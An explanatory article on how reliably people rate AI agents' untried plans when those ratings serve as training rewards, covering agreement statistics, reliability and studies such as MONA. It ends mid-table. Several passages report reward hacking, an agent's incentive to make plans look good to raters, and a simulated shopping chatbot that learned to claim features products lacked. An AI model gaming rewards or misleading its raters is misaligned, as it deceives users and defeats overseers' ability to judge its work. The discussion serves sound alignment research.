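# How reliable are human judgments of whether an AI's plan makes sense?

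## What are people judging when they rate an AI's plan, and why does training use it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a website, filling in a form or running code. Many agents write out a plan before they act, and a person can then score how much sense the plan makes as a way to reach the goal. This score is called a plausibility rating. Some training methods use plausibility ratings as the reward that shapes the agent, and a rating used this way is called an approval. Such training is only as good as the ratings, so it matters whether another person, or the same person a month later, would give the plan the same score, and whether plans with high scores are any good.

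*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people doing everyday tasks with an AI assistant. In one task, the user has an important meeting next Wednesday and wants to fly from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and back tomorrow night. Suppose the agent plans to search tomorrow's morning flights, book the cheapest, and then do the same for the evening return, and two raters, Marta and Owen, score this plan from 1 to 5. Marta gives it a 5 because it covers everything the user asked for. Owen gives it a 2 because the flights are tomorrow and the meeting is next Wednesday. Unless those are the same day, the agent will buy tickets for the wrong day without asking.

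Neither of them misread the plan. Marta checked it against the instructions, while Owen tried to picture how the trip would go. (On the scale that He and colleagues gave their own expert annotators, a plan earns a 5 if it covers all the requirements with all the necessary details, so the experts would probably have sided with Marta.)

### From a rating to a reward

This training is reinforcement learning. The agent makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-reward behaviour more common. People cannot score millions of attempts by hand, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions are then used as the reward.

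The human judgments come in two main forms, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on training from human feedback, calls ratings and rankings. A rating is a score for one output on its own, such as Marta's 5. A ranking compares two outputs. According to Lambert almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the ratings on the side. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score *r* and assumes that

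P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 1 means that raters pick A about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of zero means an even split. Suppose raters compare the flight plan with one that first asks the user to confirm the date. If half side with Marta and half with Owen, the best-fitting gap is zero. It would also be zero if every rater had tossed a coin, so the reward doesn't distinguish firm disagreement between two camps from carelessness.

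That single number also reflects much besides the merits of the plan. Lambert's list includes tone, format, length, the rater's culture and psychology, the interface, and the way the comparison was framed. Training then optimizes the system heavily for that number, and as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) put it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the finished system is "only as reliable as the reward model itself".

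### Is it right, did it work, will it work?

People who score an agent's work may be judging whether a step is correct, whether the task succeeded, or whether a plan will work, and studies do not always distinguish these questions.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had labellers judge the correctness of each step in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers could see the correct final answer and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, giving about 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions. Neutral covered cases such as a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. A step in algebra is right or wrong whatever comes after it, so labellers could judge it without predicting later steps.

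Success depends on the end state. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define it by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. That can be hard to decide even with a full record of the run. For example, they ask whether a restaurant table booked through one website counts when the user named another. They also score separately how well the agent acted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall gets full marks for its conduct, although the user doesn't get the product. The same would apply to the booking agent if every morning seat to Amsterdam had sold out. Both judgments are made after the run, using screenshots.

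Someone who rates a plan has no screenshots, so Owen has to forecast whether the plan will work, allowing for things that Rosset and colleagues would excuse, such as the chance that the seats are gone. A failed booking does not show that he forecast badly. If a plan would work nine times in ten, a high score was reasonable even the time it fails.

Forecasting suits agents better than step-by-step checking, because many of an agent's actions are neither right nor wrong in themselves. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bad click on a website, which the agent can undo with the back button. It scores actions by the estimated chance of reaching the goal and by how much each action improves that chance. It estimates both from the agent's own runs, without human raters.

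The term "process reward model" sometimes means a model that judges whether a step is correct and sometimes one that estimates the probability of eventual success, according to a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled steps in mathematical solutions by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and checking whether it reached the right answer. These labels are forecasts of success. A reward model trained on 860,000 of these examples scored 40.1 out of 100 at locating errors, while one trained on 264,000 examples that people had labelled for correctness scored 56.5. But the forecast-trained model was slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions by final answer, at 65.9% against 64.9%. The results show that forecasts of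 success and judgments of correctness are poor substitutes for each other as labels, but they come from mathematics and automatic forecasts, so they don't measure how well people judge plans.

People judging an untried plan can take "does it make sense?" to mean several things. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 experts compared pairs of research plans for 100 machine-learning goals, with one plan from a model before training and the other from the same model after training. Asked to forecast which plan would lead to better research outcomes if someone implemented it to the word, the experts chose the trained model's plan in 73.4% of comparisons. They chose it only 36.4% of the time when asked which plan was more feasible. Someone giving a single rating has to weigh outcomes against feasibility, and different raters will weigh them differently.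 The phrase "to the word" also excludes clumsy execution from the forecast. A study by He and colleagues included it by asking people whether they trusted that executing the plan could give a correct outcome.

### Why reward a plan before anyone has tried it?

One reason to train on judgments of a plan is that carrying it out can be impractical. Goel and colleagues would ideally carry out each research plan and look at the results, but experiments are slow and expensive, and in medicine trial and error on this scale is out of the question. So they trained on judgments of the plan alone. During training, an AI model judged the plans using a checklist drawn from published papers, and human experts were involved only at the end. Other work also uses AI judges. *LiteGUI* (2026) describes a reward for agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which an AI judge scores candidate plans that nobody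 executes. It calls the score "a local surrogate for plan quality" and warns against reading it as an estimate of long-term return. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs its AI judge to assess the strategy and ignore the outcome.

The other reason is safety, and here the advance judgment is wanted for its own sake. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which agents earn high rewards in ways their designers would reject. An agent trained on results will repeat whatever led to good results, including steps that nobody understands. If the booking agent's reward is a satisfaction score the user gives a week later, and an odd early step such as rewording the survey reliably raises that score, ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens that step whether or not anyone knows why it works. Under MONA, each step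 earns only an immediate reward from an overseer, who judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task without seeing the outcome. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to learn a strategy that its overseer cannot follow.

Approval in this scheme is a forecast of how useful a step will be, and Farquhar and colleagues discuss who the overseer should assume will continue the work. In the most cautious version, the overseer judges whether the step would help them finish the job personally. In the version the researchers expect to suit many cases, the overseer assumes the agent will carry on and judges how useful the step will be, without watching what the agent does next. These judgments can differ because, for example, a program can work easily from a file of ten thousand fares that would overwhelm a person.

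Under MONA, a developer cannot make up for a weak forecast by factoring the results into the rating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines this problem, in which the method gets closer to ordinary reinforcement learning the more the approval depends on achieved outcomes. The quality of the advance rating therefore matters more under MONA than elsewhere, since nothing later is allowed to correct it.

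Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to reduce performance somewhat, and in 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the day. They also concede that the agent still has an incentive to make its plan look good to the person rating it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, treat that incentive as the main danger and conclude instead that raters should see simulated consequences before they give feedback. Farquhar and colleagues reply that using hindsight makes multi-step reward hacking possible again. The two groups disagree about whether it is worse for a single plan to mislead a rater or for an agent to follow a long strategy that no rater can understand. The case for MONA looks stronger for very capable agents, but only if the ratings are reliable enough to guide training.

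### Agreeing and being right

We need a few terms from measurement theory to describe how sound these judgments are. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out a set of scores is. If five people give the flight plan 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2, the mean is 4, the squared distances are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 4, and the variance is 1.2.

Some of that spread may be random error, as when Marta hesitates between a 4 and a 5 or somebody skims the last line. Random errors tend to cancel, so if all of the 1.2 were independent random error, the average of ten raters would have an error variance of only 0.12. Systematic error goes in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on who else is rating. If Owen marks every plan a point lower than other people would, his strictness is a systematic error in a dataset that he rated alone.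 If he is one of a hundred raters picked at random, it acts as random error and mostly averages out.

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences between plans and would recur with other raters and under other conditions. Validity is how well the ratings track what they are meant to measure, which here is whether the plan is good. Suppose the user did mean tomorrow, the meeting is at ten o'clock at Amsterdam airport, and the flight takes an hour and a quarter. Marta, Owen and a third rater, Ines, compare three plans, and all three raters forget that Amsterdam is an hour ahead of London.

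| Flight leaves London | Marta | Owen | Ines | Lands, Amsterdam time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8:45 | Yes |
| 8:00 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10:15 | No |
| 9:30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11:45 | No |

The raters think the 6:30 flight is needlessly early and the 8:00 flight is ideal. Scores vary between plans but not between raters, so reliability is perfect, and it will stay perfect as long as new raters make the same mistake. Yet the scores don't show which plan works. The two plans that fail have an average score of 3, the same as the one that works, so the correlation between rating and success is zero.

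Low reliability limits validity, although high reliability does not guarantee it. A rating's correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, as long as its random errors are unrelated to that outcome. For example, ratings with a reliability of 0.49 can have a correlation of at most 0.7 with success.

Raters can share mistakes about more than made-up timetables. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on feedback given at the end of each conversation, before customers had tried what they bought. Satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value to the customer fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. The customers were simulated by another AI model, and the task was to give advice in a chat rather than to make a plan. Still, more raters of the same kind would not have helped, because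 they would have believed the same claims. Plans may mislead people in a similar way. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), an exploratory user study, found signs that letting a model refine its plan could raise trust without making people better at judging plans.

Raters can also agree with each other and still underrate a plan. In the second game of AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, top players thought the program's 37th move was a blunder and came to see it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to show a weakness of their own method, MONA. If those players' approval had been the reward, the move would have scored badly, and an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to find it.

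## How far do people agree about AI plans, and what do agreement statistics show?

Researchers measure agreement by having two or more people rate the same plans separately and then calculating how closely their ratings match. Suppose Marta and Owen each mark the same 100 plans from the booking agent as pass or fail.

| | Owen passes | Owen fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta passes | 89 | 5 | 94 |
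| Marta fails | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Marta and Owen gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 plans, so their percent agreement is 90%. But Marta failed six plans and Owen passed five of them, so their lists of failed plans have only one plan in common.

### Agreement beyond chance

Much of that 90% is luck. Both raters pass nearly everything, so their verdicts would usually match even if neither of them read the plans. Cohen's kappa, the most common statistic for two raters, allows for this:

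κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Marta and Owen each pass 94% of plans. If they assigned verdicts at random, both would pass a plan 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and both would fail it 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time, so p_e is 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.11, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

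The same number of disagreements would give a very different kappa in a more mixed set of plans. If both raters had passed 45 plans, both had failed another 45, and they had disagreed on the last ten, with each rater passing five, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

Statisticians disagree about whether this sensitivity is a fault. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, puts chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate. For Marta and Owen, that is only 0.11, so AC1 is 0.89. AC1 gives a better idea of how often two raters will match on the next plan, but kappa seems the better guide for training. An agent learns from differences in reward, so when nearly every plan gets the same score, what it learns depends on the few that score differently. Those are the plans on which Marta and Owen disagree.

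*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows this problem in real data. Scientists judged individual comments from peer reviews of finished journal papers, not plans. When they judged whether human reviewers' comments were correct, pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, while AC1 was 0.81. For AI reviewers' comments, agreement was 87.6% and kappa was 0.47. Kappa was about four times as high for the AI comments, although percent agreement was only three points higher, because the scientists' verdicts on those comments were less lopsided.

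Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", following labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Those labels don't depend on how many plans passed or how the ratings will be used.

### Near misses and larger groups

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements by their size:

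κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

In this formula, o_ij is the share of plans that one rater scored i and the other scored j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that pair of scores. The penalty is zero when the scores match and is otherwise usually the distance between them, or its square.

The choice of statistic can matter a lot for judgments of plausibility. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had eight psycholinguistics undergraduates rate the plausibility of 120 events on a four-point scale. In one set, someone catches a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. This is clearly plausible for a goalie and clearly implausible for a ballerina, with a referee and a hockey player in between. Across all pairs of raters, the average kappa was 0.529 and the average weighted kappa was 0.806, so most disagreements were small. Raters varied most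 over the "somewhat implausible" events. However, they judged single events rather than plans, and half the events were extreme by design, which makes a high weighted kappa easier to reach. A real agent may write few plans that are as clearly implausible as the ballerina example.

With three or more raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. It is based on the share of rater pairs that gave the same score to each plan. If five people score the flight plan 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2, they form ten pairs, two of which match, so that plan's share is 0.2. The average share over all plans replaces p_o, and the overall frequency of each score determines p_e. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every plan.

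Krippendorff's alpha does not need equal numbers, which makes it convenient when different people rate different plans:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same plan, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. Researchers can define disagreement to suit categories, ranks or numerical scores. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and accepts values down to about 0.67 for tentative ones.

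### From one rater to the average of several

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes closest to the definition of reliability in the previous section. It is the share of the variance in ratings that lies between plans:

ICC(1,1) = σ²_plan / (σ²_plan + σ²_error)

The plan variance is how much plans differ in the score they would get from a very large group of raters. The error variance here covers every reason why two ratings of one plan differ, although later analysis can split it by source. With k ratings of each plan, researchers estimate the ICC as

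ICC(1,1) = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_W)

where MS_W is the average variance among the ratings of a single plan and MS_B is k times the variance of the plans' mean scores. Other versions of the ICC treat a strict rater differently. If Owen scores every plan exactly one point below Marta, a "consistency" ICC ignores the gap and an "absolute agreement" ICC counts it as error.

Because independent errors tend to cancel, the average of k raters has an error variance of only σ²_error / k. The plan variance stays the same, so the ICC of the average is higher. Writing r for the ICC of one rater and r_k for the ICC of the average gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

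r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If the plan variance is 0.5 and the error variance is 1, one rater has an ICC of 0.33, the average of three raters has 0.60, and the average of ten has 0.83. The formula applies only if the extra raters resemble the first ones and make their mistakes independently, so it doesn't cover shared mistakes like the one about Amsterdam time.

Readers therefore need to know whether a published ICC describes one rater or an average. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, tested AI systems that look at a photograph of a room, read an instruction in Persian, and write a step-by-step plan for carrying it out. Three annotators, who did not know which system wrote each plan, scored 79 plans from 1 to 5 for how well they matched a reference plan written by a person. The ICC for the average of the three annotators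 was 0.863, but alpha was 0.670, and the rank correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.60 to 0.75.

Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards from 0.863 gives an ICC of about 0.68 for a single annotator, which is close to the alpha. A developer who pays three people to score each plan therefore gets ratings with a reliability of 0.86, rather than about 0.68 with one person. Either way, the ratings measure how closely a plan resembles the reference plan, so a sensible plan that used a different bowl could lose marks. One contributor wrote each reference and the research team reviewed it, but nobody wrote an independent second version.

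### Why close scores can still be unreliable

An ICC also depends on how much the plans differ in quality. Pourasghari and colleagues deliberately picked plans from across the whole range of quality, which is a reasonable way to test a scoring method but raises the ICC. If their annotators had made errors of the same size on plans with half the variance in quality, the single-annotator ICC would have fallen from 0.68 to about 0.5.

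Reviewers whose scores are closer together can still be worse at telling applications apart, as a study of grant review shows. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied four Norwegian funders whose reviewers score applications from 1 to 7. A reviewer's score was on average 0.54 points from the application's mean at the Foundation Dam and 1.00 points at the Kavli Trust. Yet the ICC for one reviewer was lower at Dam, at 0.18 compared with 0.26 at Kavli. Dam's scores varied less overall, with a standard deviation of 0.84 compared with Kavli's 1.64, so small disagreements were enough to change the order of the applications.

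The estimate can fall below zero. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the overall quality of AI agents' analyses for a lung-cancer research task. Their ICC was −0.15 for one expert and −0.36 for the average of the two. A share of variance can't be negative, but the estimate becomes negative when ratings of the same output vary more than the outputs' averages do, as can happen in a small sample. The two experts differed by 0.67 points on average, which is more than the 0.39-point difference in quality that the study was looking for between agents with and without added skills.

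This could be a problem for any training method that relies on approval. As an agent improves, it may stop writing obviously bad plans, and the rest will be closer in quality. The reliability of the ratings would then drop even if the raters were as careful as before. A reliability figure from an early, uneven batch of plans can't be carried over to later ones.

### How far people agree about finished runs

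Most of the recent figures on AI agents come from people who review a trajectory, the record of what an agent did, often with screenshots. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had nine specialists independently rate 150 runs from customer service, data analysis and document processing, using a five-point rubric for each type of step. The kappa between experts was 0.79, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.76. The experts agreed 81% of the time on which step had caused a failure, with a kappa of 0.74. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.84, which measures how well an AI judge, GPT-4o, matched human experts rather than how well the experts agreed with each other.

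Several other studies have asked people simpler questions about finished runs. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students marked each rubric item as pass or fail for agents that operate a computer, and a second student repeated the work on 30% of the runs by three of the agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had two to four people watch each run of a phone agent and decide whether it had succeeded. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers labelled 185 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces. The annotators for *Counsel* (2026) checked AI judges' verdicts on agents' runs.

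| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the agent fully completed the task | 89.2% to 98.6%; kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Whether the agent succeeded | 88.4% |
| *LocalLSTC* | Whether any of the study's labels applied | 87.6%; kappa 0.75 |
| *Counsel* | Whether an AI judge's assessment was sound | alpha about 0.78 |

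The phone-agent runs were almost evenly divided between success and failure, so 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. Agreement in all four studies is therefore similar to that among the experts in *AgentEval*. The computer-use figures also show, as Marta and Owen's table does, that higher percentage agreement can come with a lower kappa, though the difference is smaller. The agent with the highest agreement, 98.6%, had a kappa of 0.86, while another had 97.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.88.

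Agreement drops when people have to give a more detailed answer. The two researchers in *LocalLSTC* usually agreed on whether any label applied, but chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2% of runs.

### An AI judge's agreement with people is a different quantity

In *AgentEval*, the AI judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. In *LocalLSTC*, the AI model agreed with either researcher less (kappa of about 0.63) than the two researchers agreed with each other (0.75). So when a study reports only how well an AI judge agrees with people, agreement between people could be higher or lower than that figure.

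A judge could agree with people more than they agree with one another because of the square-root limit in the previous section. If any two experts correlate at 0.25, a judge free of random error could correlate with each of them at up to 0.5. Its correlation with the average of many experts could be higher still.

Some researchers set the limit on an automatic method's correlation with expert scores too low. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) treats the agreement between two experts as a practical ceiling, and concludes that its own correlation of 0.37 with averaged expert scores for the novelty of research ideas is close to the best possible. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of averaged novelty scores from the same collection of reviews at 0.415. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, 0.64, which is well above 0.37.

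Some published agreement figures involve no human ratings. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* reports alphas above 0.70 for nearly all its measures, but those alphas compare repeated runs of the same AI judge. A judge that made the same mistake every time would also get a very high alpha.

### How far people agree when nobody has seen the results

Agreement is much lower for research proposals. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals written by researchers in natural language processing with proposals written by an AI agent. Each proposal was about 900 to 1,200 words long and included a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. An AI model rewrote all of them in the same style so that reviewers could not easily guess the author. The reviewers were 79 researchers, nearly all of whom had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. They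 wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each.

To measure consistency, Si and colleagues randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, checked whether the other group's scores sorted those proposals the same way, and averaged the result over 20 random splits. Consistency was 56.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same kind of measure gave 66.0% for papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for 1,200 submissions on language models to the ICLR conference in 2024.

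Si and colleagues think the most likely reason is that conference reviewers can see experimental results and their own reviewers could not. That is plausible, but the proposals may also have been more alike than conference papers are. They were all about ways of prompting language models and followed the same template. Similar items are harder to rank consistently, as with the Norwegian grants.

The overall score correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and how novel (0.73) reviewers found the idea, but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10), so it was not a plausibility rating either. Reviewers also agreed less about feasibility than about novelty. When Yu and colleagues reanalysed the individual scores, those from two halves of a proposal's reviewers correlated at 0.262 on novelty and only 0.123 on feasibility.

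Since each half contains only some of the reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula can estimate the reliability of the full average. With k = 2, it gives 0.415 for novelty and 0.22 for feasibility. Proposals had a little over two reviewers each, so one reviewer's feasibility score would have a reliability of about 0.1, and reaching 0.75 would take roughly 25 reviewers per proposal. The feasibility estimates are rough and come from a modest number of reviews, but they are very low, and feasibility is the rating closest to "would this plan work?"

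The raw scores also suggest little agreement. *Navigating Ideation Space* compared pairs of expert novelty scores, on the ten-point scale, for 98 of the ideas. The two scores were the same 19.6% of the time, were within one point of each other 49.1% of the time, and differed by 1.8 points on average. Given the spread of scores, reviews of two different ideas would differ by about 2 points on average.

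### Grant review, the longest-studied case

For decades, funders have asked experts to judge untried research plans, so grant review has far more data than any study of AI. It is also a favourable case in some respects, because the reviewers are specialists who take the job seriously and usually work from published criteria.

The Norwegian study, by Hesselberg and colleagues, is among the largest. Its main analysis used 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews collected, covering 24,690 applications. The ICC for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the four funders. Applications had 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers on average, and averaging their scores raised the ICC to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 reviewers per application at the Norwegian Cancer Society, 9 at the Kavli Trust and 14 at the Foundation Dam.

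Older studies from other countries found similar values. Hesselberg and colleagues cite single-reviewer ICCs of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. However, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a randomized trial, describes an almost identical range for the US funder, 0.18 to 0.37, as ICCs of average ratings. If 0.37 is the reliability of one reviewer, the mean of four reviewers would have a reliability of 0.70, but if 0.37 is the reliability of the mean of four, one reviewer has a reliability of only 0.13.

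Reviewers can appear to agree about bad proposals because of where the cutoff is set. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, even though their scores were further apart for the weaker applications. The cutoff was a score of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), so scores of 3 and 4 counted as agreement, while scores of 1 and 2 counted as disagreement. An approval scheme that turned scores into pass or fail would create the same effect.

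Experts sometimes agree closely about untried plans. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examined a large set of applications to a European fellowship programme and found very high agreement among experts, even before they met to discuss their scores. The paper attributes this partly to the competition attracting strong proposals, which generally scored high. Scores are likely to be close when most of them are high, as at the Foundation Dam, so close scores alone don't show that the experts could tell which proposals were better.

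*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that research has found modest agreement in every discipline and country, and that grant reviewers agree considerably less than journal reviewers. This matches the gap Si and colleagues found between proposals and conference papers. In both comparisons, people agree more when they can see the results.

### Is it the rubric or the hindsight?

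People seem to agree well when they check something against a reference or a strict rubric, and badly when they have to forecast. But raters in the studies of finished runs had a checklist and the benefit of hindsight, while those judging proposals had neither. The two groups of studies also differ in their raters, their scales and the variety of what people rated. A fairer test would compare different questions within a single study.

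*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. Two annotators judged plans for answering queries with a set of software tools. When they labelled each plan on one rubric item at a time, they agreed on 90.9% of 1,680 labels, with a kappa of 0.82. Agreement was lower for overall judgments on a longer scale. The study also reports weighted kappas of 0.70 and 0.66, but these measure how similar the annotators' plans were when each wrote or revised one independently, and people can write different plans even when they agree about a plan's faults.

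So a checklist can produce high agreement about a plan without any record of how the plan turned out. The robot plans of Pourasghari and colleagues support this, because annotators compared them with a reference and not with the results of carrying them out. Si and colleagues' reviewers also had a detailed form that defined every score, but it did not help much. Even when the form defines a 7 for feasibility, the reviewer still has to forecast whether the project will run into trouble. A rubric seems to raise agreement when it replaces the forecast with something the rater can look up.

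*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a further hint by comparing people with AI judges. Eight annotators scored the final plans from 240 attempts at household tasks, but only one person rated each attempt, so there is no figure for agreement between people. On six of eight criteria, the person's score exactly matched the average of three AI judges at least 60% of the time. The two exceptions were whether the tools, used as proposed, could physically produce the intended effect, and whether the plan would accomplish the task. One plan for juicing an orange involved freezing the segments and letting them drip through a pair of chopsticks. Seeing that this won't produce much juice takes more imagination than checking whether a household is likely to own chopsticks.

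Hindsight does not guarantee agreement either. Rosset and colleagues found that AI judges matched human labels less well on how an agent had behaved than on whether it had succeeded, although both judgments came after the run. In the study of peer-review comments, scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct and only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Agreement corrected for chance was similar on the two questions, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.31. Chance agreement was higher on the first question because it had two possible answers and the answer was nearly always "correct", while the second had three.

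*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) does report good agreement on a forecast. Two experienced researchers predicted which of two research proposals would have more impact through citations, and they agreed on 12 of 15 pairs (kappa 0.625). With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Each pair compared an AI model's proposal with a reconstructed reference proposal, so the choice may have been easy if one kind was usually much better.

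The pattern therefore holds fairly well, although checklists achieve agreement partly by changing the question. Marta and Owen would agree that the flight plan includes an outbound flight, a return flight and a search for the lowest fare, but they would still disagree about whether it gets the user to the meeting. A developer could train on the checklist ratings, which would be reliable but would only measure whether a plan is complete.

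None of these studies of agents measured how much people agree when they predict whether an agent's untried plan will work. The closest evidence comes from feasibility scores for research proposals and scores for grant applications, where the reliability of one expert's rating is roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reliability may be higher for everyday plans such as booking a flight, which are probably easier to judge than research. The values of 0.75 and above are not evidence of this, because they come from finished runs rather than untried plans.

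## How can the variance in ratings be split between its sources?

An ICC has a single error term, so it doesn't show a developer what to fix. Hiring more raters will help if Owen is stricter than Marta or reads the same plan differently, but not if the scores depend on the wording of a question that every rater answers. Generalizability theory, or G theory, estimates how much each source contributes to the variance. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set it out in their 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

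The theory first requires the developer to decide which other ratings would have been just as acceptable. For example, the developer might accept ratings from any trained rater, using any of several clear wordings of the question. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, calls this range of acceptable conditions the universe of generalization. A plan's universe score is its average score over that whole universe. Nobody can observe the universe score, so the developer estimates it by averaging a few ratings.

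### A small example with two raters

Suppose Marta and Owen score four plans for the Amsterdam trip, both answering the same question.

| Plan | Marta | Owen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book tomorrow's cheapest flights | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ask the user to confirm the date, then book | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Email a travel agent and wait for a reply | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Look for a train instead | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
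| Mean | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

Each score is the sum of the overall mean, a plan effect, a rater effect and a remainder. For example, Owen gave the first plan a 2. The overall mean is 3.25, the plan's mean is 0.25 above that, and Owen's mean is 0.75 below it, so the first three parts add up to 2.75. The remainder is −0.75, because Owen marked this plan down by more than his usual strictness would explain.

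A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance of each part. The usual method starts from mean squares. To get one, add up the squared effects over all eight scores and divide by the number of effects that are free to vary. The mean square is 1.83 for plans, 4.50 for raters and 0.50 for the remainder. Some of the spread between plan means comes from the remainder rather than from the plans, so the next step subtracts it:

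σ²_plan = (1.83 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.67

σ²_rater = (4.50 − 0.50) / 4 = 1.00

σ²_remainder = 0.50

The divisors are 2 and 4 because each plan's mean covers two scores and each rater's mean covers four. These formulas appear in *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education. In this tiny dataset, the difference in strictness between Marta and Owen accounts for more variance than the plans do.

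### Seven sources of variance

To find out how much the framing matters, the raters have to score the same plans under several framings. In the full design, every rater scores every plan under every framing, and a score is

X_prf = μ + ν_p + ν_r + ν_f + ν_pr + ν_pf + ν_rf + ν_prf

where p stands for the plan, r for the rater, f for the framing and μ for the overall mean. Each ν is an effect that averages zero. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of a single score:

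σ²(X) = σ²_p + σ²_r + σ²_f + σ²_pr + σ²_pf + σ²_rf + σ²_prf

The variances in this table are invented, and the rest of the section uses them to show how the method works.

| Component | What it means | Example | Invented variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plans differ in their universe scores | Confirming the date first is a better plan, whoever rates it and whatever the form looks like | 0.30 |
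| Rater | Some raters are more severe | Owen scores every plan lower than Marta does | 0.10 |
| Framing | Some framings raise or lower every score | All plans score higher when the agent's explanation comes with them | 0.05 |
| Plan-by-rater | Raters put the plans in a different order | Owen cares most about the date and Marta about completeness | 0.20 |
| Plan-by-framing | The order of the plans changes with the framing | Numbered steps help long plans more than short ones | 0.10 |
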